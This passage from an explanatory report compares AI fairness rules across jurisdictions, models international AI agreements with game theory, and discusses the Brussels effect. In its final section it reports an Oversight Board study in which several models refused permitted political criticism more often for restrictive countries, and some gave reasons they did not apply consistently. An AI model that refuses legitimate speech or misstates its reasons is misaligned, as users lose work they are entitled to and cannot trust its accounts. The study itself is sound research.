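Fairness became a matter of access. On this view, a system that is equally accurate for every group could still be unfair if using it takes a smartphone, electricity and fast internet that many people lack. Standard bias tests would not detect the problem because they compare only people the system has processed, which excludes those who could never use it.

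The study is too small to show how common these definitions are. Oguine and colleagues identified 62 suitable people, of whom 17 agreed to take part and 14 completed an interview. Seven of the ten countries had a single participant. All of the participants were experts, so the study includes the farmers only through experts' accounts. The question also invited people to stress what was distinctive about their culture. One participant each from the United States and France is too few to establish that Western experts would answer differently. The paper also credits the remark about Māori families to someone its own table lists under Bangladesh, so either a label is wrong or an outsider was describing Māori culture.

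Oguine and colleagues caution that the answers do not represent the participants' cultures. But the interviews do show that people who work on AI attach quite different meanings to the same five words. Those meanings may not follow national borders, since values vary so much within countries.

### Fairness in European, American and Chinese law

The EU's AI Act addresses bias largely through requirements on data and testing. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, though the Act sets no numerical limit on them.

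Older EU equality directives define discrimination. They cover indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

Those equality rules already apply to employers who use AI, but Article 10 does not yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and those for hiring software now begin on 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). In the foreword, Dhar credits the AI Act with about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the index's first edition. Some of those protections cannot be enforced until the postponed duties begin.

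The US federal government regards some attempts to correct bias as biased themselves. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. Developers with no federal customers can ignore the order. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), which compares policy documents from 2017 to 2024, describes the American approach as market-driven and reliant on voluntary frameworks. The July 2025 order fits that description poorly because it makes a model's ideology a condition of sale to the government.

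Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, sets out a process for discouraging, challenging and possibly overriding state AI laws, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Colorado's 2024 law was an obvious target. It required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differences in how a system affects different groups, even unintended ones.

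Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to stop Colorado's law in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. The department argued that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups. It also objected that the law exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) quoted the department's claim that the law would require developers to "discriminate based on race, sex, religion" and other protected characteristics. Both sides say they oppose discrimination, but Colorado's law counted unequal results as well as unequal treatment as discrimination, while the department uses the word for measures a company might take to make results more equal.

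*Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement of the Colorado AI Act on 27 April. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, before the old law had taken effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights. The state has thus moved most of its attention from fairness to transparency, but the new law still voids contract clauses that would indemnify a company for its own discriminatory use of such tools (Holland & Knight, 2026).

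The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the state's attorney general would hold a hearing on detailed rules on 26 October, while enforcement was suspended and xAI's lawsuit continued. A July 2026 federal proposal against state AI laws specifically mentioned the old law even after its repeal, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), perhaps as a warning to other states.

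China's main rule on chatbots combines protections against discrimination with political requirements. Article 4 of its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, requires services for the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, and requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and other characteristics. The twelve official core socialist values include freedom, democracy, equality and justice. A comparison based only on keywords would therefore suggest, misleadingly, that China and the EU largely agree.

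Under TC260-003, a Chinese technical document from 2024, providers must keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. Providers also need a set of questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of these. The second threshold stops a provider from passing the test with a chatbot that refuses everything. China thus has numerical limits on what a chatbot may discuss, but the Interim Measures set none on how unequally an AI system may treat two groups. The Measures may not even cover software that a company uses only to rank its own job applicants, because they apply to services that generate content for the public.

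### One hiring decision under several laws

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs at a large employer. The first group has 60 qualified applicants and the second has 40. A perfectly accurate AI system selects exactly the qualified applicants, so the selection rates are 60% and 40%, and the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67.

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a guideline under which a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths, or 0.8, is generally evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact on the group with the lower rate. The accurate system falls below 0.8, as any perfectly accurate system would here, because its ratio always equals the ratio between the two groups' shares of qualified people. The employer can reach 0.8 in several ways, but each has a drawback.

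| Selected from first group | Selected from second group | Ratio | Unqualified people selected | Qualified people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 8 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0 | 10 |
| 55 | 45 | 0.82 | 5 | 5 |

In the second row, the employer hires everyone who is qualified and eight people who are not. In the third, it hires no unqualified people but turns away ten qualified people from the first group. If the employer has exactly 100 jobs to fill, it can do neither, and the last row shows the smallest change that meets the guideline.

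A lawyer who thinks that discrimination means treating individuals differently because of their group would accept the first row but object to any other row the employer reached by considering group membership. This is close to the Justice Department's position, and older legislation supports it. Since 1991, federal law has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests for people of different races or sexes.

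A lawyer who looks at effects would start with the first row but might not condemn it. The four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb about evidence, and an employer who falls below it can still argue that the selection method measures what the job requires. The employer here would have a strong defence because everyone it rejected was unqualified. Colorado's 2024 law required reasonable care and set no ratio, so it alone would not have obliged the employer to hire the extra eight.

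European lawyers would ask a similar question, but without a fixed number. The gap between 60% and 40% could well count as a "particular disadvantage", and the employer would then have to justify its criteria. EU law also restricts the remedy. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better-qualified rivals. Hiring eight unqualified people would be even harder to defend.

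The example assumes that everyone knows who is qualified, but real disputes are often about this. Suppose the employer measures qualification with a written test, and eight good candidates in the second group fail because it uses vocabulary the job does not require. The true numbers of qualified candidates are then 60 and 48, and the system that selected 40 from the second group was wrong about eight people. Selecting 48 gives a ratio of 0.8 in both cases, but it lowers the standard in the original example and corrects an error in this one. The remedies also differ, because an employer who finds that a question has nothing to do with the job can drop it for all applicants, which narrows the gap without treating anyone differently because of their group.

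### Contradictions and extra costs

Two laws contradict each other only when every way of obeying one breaks the other. Many differences between laws only make compliance more expensive. If Colorado requires transparency about automated decisions and the EU requires an examination of training data, a developer can do both, but it will pay for more lawyers and tests. Small firms will feel this expense more than large ones.

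The Justice Department's case against Colorado comes close to alleging that employers could not obey both state and federal law. That would have been true if the only way to comply with Colorado's 2024 law had been to select people by group, because federal law bans separate cut-off scores. But an employer could probably have obeyed both laws, since it could also have shown reasonable care by testing its software, keeping records and dropping criteria that did not predict performance. The department's worry is more plausible as a prediction about behaviour. A cautious company might quietly adjust its results by group because unequal results could lead to a lawsuit. Colorado repealed the law before any final ruling on the question.

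Rules about content can contradict each other more directly. If a user asks a chatbot how many people the Chinese army killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989, a subject that China censors, a provider following Chinese rules would have the chatbot refuse to answer. Executive Order 14319 requires models that US federal agencies buy to put historical accuracy first. No single default behaviour would satisfy both governments, but each rule covers different customers, so a developer could comply with both by paying to maintain two versions. That would no longer work if either government insisted on the same answer worldwide.

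Separate versions don't help when both duties apply to the same system in the same place. An employer can calculate the ratio between two ethnic groups only if it knows which applicants belong to each. If one law requires the calculation and another prohibits recording anyone's ethnicity, the employer cannot comply with both. Jobin and colleagues found the same tension within the ethics guidelines, which call for larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias but also for more individual control over personal data. The AI Act addresses it with an exception that lets developers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. The exception applies only to EU law, so a developer that wants to run the same test on applicants in another country needs permission under that country's privacy law.

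## Why agreement between states is harder than a national decision

When the US Justice Department and Colorado disagreed about fairness, a federal court could block Colorado's law. No court has that power over China and the United States. Nations "dwell in perpetual anarchy", the political scientist Kenneth Oye wrote in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), meaning that no authority stands above them. A nation therefore cannot guarantee that it will keep a promise, even when every nation would be better off if they all kept their promises.

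### Legislatures and negotiations

| | National legislature | Negotiation between states |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the final say? | The legislature, within limits set by a constitution | Each government, for its own country |
| Whom does a rule bind without their vote? | Everyone in the country, including the losing side | No state that has not consented |
| Who enforces it? | Regulators, police and courts | Each state at home; against a state, mainly the other parties |
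| Who can leave? | People and companies, by moving away | Usually any state, after giving notice |

A legislature can pass an AI law by 51 votes to 49, and the losing side has to obey it. At a treaty conference, two-thirds of the states can normally adopt a text, but the treaty binds only the states that then consent to it, usually by ratifying it. A state may also attach reservations, which exempt it from particular provisions, unless the treaty prohibits them. Negotiators therefore have to persuade dissenting governments, because outvoting them doesn't bind them. A government that stays out can let developers who dislike the treaty operate from its territory.

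Enforcement is also weaker. A serious breach allows the other parties to suspend the treaty, but suspending an AI safety treaty to punish the offender would relax rules that protect their own citizens.

A state can also leave an agreement after joining it. Many treaties have a withdrawal clause, and even a treaty without one sometimes allows withdrawal on twelve months' notice. In 2013, Canada left both the International Tropical Timber Organization and the UN convention on desertification. *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* observes that in many countries a government can leave an environmental agreement more easily than it can join one. A treaty on AI would have to survive changes of government in every member state.

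### A common rule that both countries want

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can distinguish the reasons states fail to agree. In the invented tables below, countries A and B each choose a rule, and a higher number means a better result for that country.

Suppose state A wants developers to put visible labels on AI-generated images, while state B prefers hidden watermarks. Both would rather have one shared rule than make every developer build two systems.

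| | B requires labels | B requires watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| A requires labels | A 3, B 2 | A 1, B 1 |
| A requires watermarks | A 0, B 0 | A 2, B 3 |

If both countries require labels, neither gains by switching alone, since A's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 and B's from 2 to 1. The same is true if both require watermarks. Game theorists call this situation Battle of the Sexes, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, treats standard-setting as an example of it. The countries need to settle on one rule, which a standards body or even a coin toss could choose. *Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) describes such arrangements as self-enforcing, because a country that departs from the shared rule immediately hurts itself.

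Countries can still take years to agree on a rule, especially one that will last. Suppose they receive these payoffs every year. If A accepts watermarks now, it gets 2 a year. If it insists on labels for one year and B then gives in, A gets 1 in the first year and 3 a year afterwards. Over two years, A would get 4 either way, so it has no reason to hold out, but over twenty years it would get 58 by holding out and 40 by accepting. B can make the same calculation, and both lose at least 1 for every year they both hold out.

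Earlier theorists had stressed that states cooperate more readily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon agreed that this expectation makes an agreement easier to enforce, but showed that it can also make states bargain harder over the terms. States can also bluff, because neither side knows the worst terms the other would accept.

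### A rule that each country gains by breaking

Now suppose the countries are considering strict safety tests for new AI models. Both would be safer with strict tests, but developers tend to move to whichever country has laxer rules.

| | B tests strictly | B tests loosely |
|---|---|---|
| A tests strictly | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| A tests loosely | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

If country B is strict, country A gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being strict. A does better with lax tests whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and signing a treaty does not solve it, because each country would still gain 1 by breaking its promise.

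The countries need enforcement. If inspectors caught every violation, a penalty of more than 1 would remove the temptation to violate the agreement. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed 2, and if they caught a tenth, it would have to exceed 10.

Repeated dealings can partly replace a penalty. Suppose each country stays strict until the other cheats, then becomes lax permanently. A country that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, so cheating is worthwhile only if its government cares more about the first year than about all later years combined. A government that expected to gain a permanent lead in AI within a year might well have that preference.

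Treaty members can also restrict trade with outsiders. *Earth stewardship* attributes part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, to the threat of such restrictions. Suppose a strict country's trade restrictions reduce a lax partner's payoff by 2. A country that stays lax while the other is strict now gets 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by being strict too. But if both are lax, neither imposes restrictions, and a country that became strict alone would fall from 2 to 1. Both countries would therefore keep strict tests once they both had them, but neither would want to adopt them first.

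Researchers disagree about whether competition over advanced AI is a Prisoner's Dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* classifies it as one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), about the race to build artificial general intelligence, argues that mutual restraint is better for each country than racing alone, because a race makes catastrophe more likely for the leader too. In the table, this would mean cutting each 4 to, say, 2.5. Each country would then want to be strict as long as it was confident that the other would be. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. The remedy is reassurance, for example through inspections. But governments act on their own estimates of the risk, and a government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely will still expect to get 4.

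According to Fearon, nearly every attempt at international cooperation poses a bargaining problem first and usually an enforcement problem afterwards. Two governments that both want strict tests may disagree about what to test for, and once they agree, each can still gain by cheating.

### A rule that neither country wants to share

Suppose state A wants AI assistants to explain the case against a religion to anyone who asks, and state B prohibits such explanations. As a compromise, the two states consider allowing the explanations only for university students of religion.

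| | B keeps its own rule | B adopts the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its own rule | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 1 |
| A adopts the compromise | A 1, B 3 | A 2, B 2 |

In a simple example, two countries each choose between their own AI rule and a compromise. A country's own rule is worth 3 to it. The compromise is worth 1, plus another 1 if both countries adopt it, because developers then need only one version of a system. Each country therefore does best by keeping its own rule, whatever the other does.

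A would like B to adopt A's rule outright, which would be worth 4 to A, 1 more than if each country kept its own rule. But if A's rule has no value to B beyond the savings for developers, B would get only 1, a loss of 2. A's gain is too small to compensate B, so the best solution is to have no common rule, as long as each country's rule affects only its own territory.

Oye calls this situation Deadlock. He advises checking whether states in conflict have any shared interest before asking why they failed to act on it. Likewise, when states cooperate, an observer should check whether any of them had a reason not to. If nearly every government signs a declaration on AI ethics, that may be because it requires nothing they were not already doing.

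### Why voting does not settle it

States could agree in advance to accept majority decisions, as EU members do on many subjects. But a majority may not have a consistent view. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to help publish an article naming police officers who were at a violent protest. If privacy comes first, the assistant helps but leaves out the names. If free expression comes first, it includes them, and if public order comes first, it refuses and alerts the authorities. Three countries rank these values as follows.

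| Country | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Privacy | Free expression | Public order |
| B | Free expression | Public order | Privacy |
| C | Public order | Privacy | Free expression |

Countries A and C prefer privacy to free expression, A and B prefer free expression to public order, and B and C prefer public order to privacy. Whichever value the three countries choose, a majority would prefer another.

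Suppose most states prefer privacy to free expression, public order to privacy, and free expression to public order. If they vote on two of these values first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the agenda effectively makes the decision. For example, if public order is held back, privacy defeats free expression and then loses to public order.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that a method of combining individual rankings into a collective one might reasonably meet:

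- It works for any set of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that no method can meet all five when there are more than two options.

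One way out is to tolerate some inconsistency about ties. According to the encyclopedia, Allan Gibbard proved that this leaves only systems in which every member of some group has a veto. If that group includes all the states, the result resembles decision by consensus. In the example, the three countries don't all agree on the order of any two values, so consensus would leave all three values tied. Another way is to let voters grade the options, which can show how strongly they feel, but a government would have a reason to exaggerate.

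The theorem shows that votes can cycle, but many sets of rankings produce a clear winner. It applies equally to a national parliament and a conference of states. But a parliament already has rules about who sets the agenda and when voting stops, and the losers usually accept the outcome. States would have to agree on those rules first, and each could work out which rules favoured it.

### One vote per state or per person

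States would also have to decide who gets a vote. Suppose the three countries are considering a single rule that would put privacy first.

| Country | Population | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million | 6 million | 4 million |
| B | 20 million | 12 million | 8 million |
| C | 70 million | 21 million | 49 million |
| Total | 100 million | 39 million | 61 million |

The rule passes by two to one if each country has one vote and follows its own majority, but it fails by 61% to 39% if each person has one vote.

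Giving each state one vote produces very different results from giving each person one vote. Each of the 193 members of the UN General Assembly has one vote, and important questions need a two-thirds majority, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. WFM Canada (2017), a world federalist group, calculated that the 65 least populous states, with about 1% of the world's people, could block such a majority. According to UNPA Campaign's *How democratic is the General Assembly of the United Nations?*, the 128 least populous states have about two-thirds of the votes and 8.4% of the world's people. Both groups want to reform the UN, but their politics don't affect the arithmetic. With one vote per person, India and China together would have more than a third of the votes, and small countries would have almost no say.

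The EU combines the two methods. Many decisions by its governments need the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the population. The privacy rule would fail this test because A and B have only 30% of the population. A rule that only C supported would also fail. Requiring both majorities protects small and large countries, but it leads to more stalemates.

### Secrecy and rivalry

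*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) points out that governments and companies have competitive reasons to hide what their AI systems can do, which makes their promises less credible. Secrecy also makes violations harder to detect, so only a very large penalty would deter them. The paper describes global coordination as unrealistic under current conditions and recommends starting with domestic measures, agreements between two countries, or groups of laboratories. Oye noted that such small groups reach agreement more easily but achieve less. A treaty on safety tests that left out a major AI power would let that country benefit from lax testing.

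Rivalry can prevent an agreement even when cheating is impossible. Suppose that, in the earlier choice between labels and watermarks, each government cares only about its lead over the other. If both adopt labels, A gets 3 and B gets 2, so A is ahead by 1. If each keeps its preferred rule, they are level. B would now rather have no common rule than accept labels, and A would reject watermarks for the same reason. Each country still gains as much from each outcome as before, but no agreement is acceptable to both.

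*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies the idea of the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself and frightens others into arming too. This can happen even if every state prefers peace, because none can be sure that the others will keep their word. In a scenario in *GT-HarmBench*, a defence minister is negotiating limits on autonomous weapons with a rival country. A strict limit that both sides could verify would preserve the military balance and reduce the danger of accidental escalation, but the minister's best outcome is to speed up while the rival holds back.

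### Mistrust and misunderstanding

Governments can also fail to agree because they misunderstand each other. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, name mistrust as one of the biggest barriers to cooperation, particularly between the United States and China. They argue that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings undermine trust, relative to fundamental disagreements. This does not imply that misunderstandings matter more than disagreements, and they accept that deep differences remain, for instance over the relationship between the individual and the state.

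Westerners often assume that China cares little about privacy, even though its government banned 100 apps in 2019 for breaking its data privacy standards. Chinese scholars said that people in China tend to judge the West by the United States and overlook Europe's different privacy laws. China's social credit system was a patchwork of separate schemes, and financial institutions issued most of the scores, but Western commentators have often described it as a single score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. Language adds to these misunderstandings, since few Western researchers read Chinese, though Chinese researchers usually read English.

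These examples show that misunderstandings exist, but not how often they have prevented an agreement. The paper draws on literature and a July 2019 workshop for academics from Britain, China and Japan, who were probably more optimistic about cooperation than their governments. The ban on apps is also ambiguous evidence, because a government can restrict companies' use of personal data while keeping its own wide access to the data.

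Misunderstanding probably does the most harm when it makes a solvable problem look hopeless. If European officials wrongly believe that China places no value on privacy, they may never propose a common rule that both sides would have accepted. Better understanding does less to prevent cheating, since two governments that understood each other perfectly could still each gain from looser safety tests. Better understanding can also reveal that a disagreement is real. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues credit campaigners and experts with getting the UN to discuss autonomous weapons, and 28 countries supported a ban by 2018. But the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed a ban on these weapons, and China wanted to ban only their use, not their development.

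### The same problems inside countries

National decisions are not always easier. Federations have to divide power between central and regional governments, as the American dispute over state AI laws illustrates. In a divided society, a bare majority may pass a law that a large minority will not obey. India has long applied different family laws to Hindus, Muslims and Christians instead of one common law.

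The contrast between independent states and their parts is also a matter of degree. American states must obey federal courts and cannot legally secede. EU members can be outvoted and must obey a common court, but they can leave, as Britain did in 2020. Even independent states often keep their agreements. Keohane argues in *After Hegemony* that they can cooperate without a dominant power forcing them to, and that international regimes (shared rules and the organisations that support them) make cooperation easier.

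Governments also agree about many of the harms AI can do. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues suggest starting with threats to safety and security, since people in every culture value both. No government wants criminals to use AI voices to defraud its citizens, so each has reason to prohibit this even without a treaty. But a government may be less keen to spend money on catching swindlers who operate from its territory and defraud only foreigners, so governments still need enforcement across borders even though they all dislike fraud.

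## How one jurisdiction's values reach people elsewhere

Governments that cannot agree on a rule still affect each other's citizens. A company may apply one market's law to all its customers, and a model may limit political speech for users in countries that have no such limits. A developer's home government may also decide who can use a model.

### The Brussels effect

Many companies follow European Union rules even for products they sell elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, named this pattern after the city where the EU has its main institutions. Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014) sets out the conditions for it. The jurisdiction needs a large market, capable regulators and a preference for strict rules. Its rules must also apply to something companies cannot easily move to a laxer country, such as a chatbot company's European customers. Capital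 does not meet this condition because a bank can move it. Finally, companies must prefer a single standard to separate versions, usually because separate versions would be illegal, technically infeasible or too expensive.

Bradford calls the Brussels Effect de facto when companies follow EU rules abroad even though no local law requires it. It becomes de jure when other countries pass similar laws, often because exporters that already comply want their domestic competitors to bear the same costs.

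Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expressed the choice between one version and two as a comparison of profits. They start with a company that has decided to stay in Europe and has therefore already paid to design a compliant product. Outside Europe, it can sell the same product or build a second one without the European features. In simplified form, it will sell the compliant product everywhere if

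D > L + V

D is the cost of building and maintaining a second version. L is the revenue the company would lose by selling the compliant version outside Europe, and V is the extra running cost of compliance there. The original design cost does not appear because the company pays it either way.

Suppose one company sells software that analyzes hospital scans, and EU rules affect how the company selects training data and tests the model. Another company runs a chatbot and must tell Europeans who use it that they are talking to a machine.

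| | Scan-reading software | Chatbot notice |
|---|---|---|
| Second version (D) | 20 | 0.1 |
| Revenue lost abroad (L) | 3 | 1 |
| Extra running cost abroad (V) | 5 | 0 |
| Cheaper choice | One version everywhere, since 20 > 8 | Notice in Europe only, since 0.1 < 1 |

The hospital software would need a second round of training and testing, while the chatbot company only has to switch a notice on or off by country. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted a weak effect from such notices, unless customers came to see them as a sign of quality. If the notice raised revenue abroad by €1 million, L would be −1 and the company would show it everywhere. Bradford told the Revue Européenne du Droit that some companies keep one standard for the sake of a uniform brand, even though they could divide their products.

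The inequality implies that rules about how developers build a model will spread more easily than rules about what it says, because training a second model costs much more than changing the instructions or filters for European users. Some rules allow either approach. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, including general systems that lack adequate safeguards. Its suggested safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. A developer that trains its model to refuse changes it for users everywhere, but it could instead filter only European users' requests.

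Bradford argues that when two equally powerful regulators disagree, the stricter one prevails. This makes sense for rules on privacy or chemicals, where a product that satisfies the strict rule usually satisfies the lax one too. But if one government requires an AI system to give an answer that another prohibits, neither rule is stricter. Siegmann and Anderljung assumed for simplicity that an EU-compliant product would be legal everywhere, and acknowledged that incompatible laws would undermine the spread of EU rules.

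### Whom the AI Act covers

Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers any company that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and providers and users outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. The exemptions include systems solely for military purposes or scientific research, and many open-source systems.

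The EU AI Act covers companies outside the EU if the output of their AI systems is used in the EU. Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that a European company could otherwise avoid the Act by sending data to a contractor abroad and receiving only the results. If a German employer pays a Kenyan firm to use AI to rank applicants for jobs in Berlin, the Act covers the Kenyan firm even if its software never leaves Nairobi. The recital refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", while Article 2 requires only that the output is used there. The difference would matter to the firm if it ranked applicants for a Kenyan client that passed the results to a Berlin office without telling the firm.

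If the same firm ranks Kenyans for jobs in Kenya, the Act does not apply. Those applicants benefit from European rules only if the firm finds it cheaper to treat all its clients alike.

### The AI Act's influence so far

Hopes for the AI Act's global influence rested largely on the example of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites gave American users the right both to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere. Six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, had adopted similar rules by 2021.

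The AI Act has had less visible influence than the GDPR. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers of language models still used the GDPR's terminology in their privacy policies, but that the AI Act had left "only faint traces". Only the French company Mistral referred to it explicitly. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the GDPR regulates privacy policies directly, while compliance with the AI Act would appear mainly in technical documents. Most of the Act's duties had also not yet taken effect.

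Legislators outside the EU have borrowed selectively from its AI law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring, much like the EU's high-risk category. But its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), while the EU's can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Colorado's 2024 law also focused on high-risk systems, but the state replaced it before it took effect. Japan's 2025 law instead promotes AI development and contains no penalties for companies.

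Some companies have responded to strict European rules by keeping products out of Europe instead of adapting them. In June 2024, Apple postponed the European launch of its Apple Intelligence features, citing EU competition rules for large platforms. It brought them to European iPhones on 31 March 2025. Under Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, companies based in the EU may not build with the model's image-reading versions, though Europeans may use products that others build with them. The AI Act was not the main reason in either case. When a company keeps a product out of Europe, European rules have no influence on that product anywhere, but Apple's return suggests that staying out of so large a market is hard to sustain.

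The July 2026 amendment further delayed the main test of the AI Act's influence. Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The amendment's stated reasons were late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. Capable regulators are one of Bradford's conditions for a Brussels effect, so the delay weakens the case for one, at least for now.

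The National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the amendment for a general pause. According to *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), the Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Siegmann and Anderljung expected those duties to have little effect abroad. Their main prediction, that the high-risk duties would have much more effect, is still untested.

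General-purpose models may offer better evidence in the meantime of how the EU's AI Act affects people elsewhere. Their developers have had duties under the Act since August 2025 and can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. When developers test a model for serious risks, they usually do so once rather than separately for each country, so tests for European regulators could benefit users everywhere. But several signatories were already running such tests, so it is hard to know how much the EU has added.

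### Political criticism and the Oversight Board study

Limits on speech can also reach people through a model's training, even when no law imposes those limits on them. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* tested whether language models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Board is a panel of experts that decides disputes about content on Meta's platforms Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds it through an independent trust.

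In March 2026, the Board's researchers put seven requests to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI:

- Two asked for political criticism, in a protest flyer and a satirical poem.
- Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution was doing a good job, whether there were good reasons to support them, and whether there were good reasons to protest against them.
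- Two concerned violence, and asked for a theoretical justification of it and a satirical poem that depicted or endorsed it.

The researchers made each request about four targets, such as a named president or the government in general, in each of ten jurisdictions. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. With five repetitions, the researchers made 14,000 requests and received 13,524 responses. They sent all the requests in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

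The models refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems about the restrictive jurisdictions, but only 14% of those about the permissive ones. These rates varied greatly between models. The models refused 41% of requests for opinions in both groups, and 92% and 94% of requests for violent content, respectively.

| Model | Developer | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
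|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

The developer's home country does not explain the pattern. The American model Llama 4 Maverick had a slightly wider gap than either DeepSeek model, and Google's two models behaved quite differently from each other.

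Some refusals mentioned foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer criticising the king of Thailand, replying that it could not produce content that violates lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting a monarch a crime. Other refusals cited policies that the models did not apply consistently. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, at one point replying that it could not criticise any political leader in this way. But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Board cautions that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused.

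The study found a correlation between speech laws and refusals, but the Board says it cannot determine the cause. Developers may have deliberately restricted certain subjects, or the models may have picked up the pattern from their training text or later safety training. There are also exceptions to the correlation. Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, which suggests that models react partly to how contentious a subject is. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all five flyers against Turkey's president, despite Turkey's speech laws.

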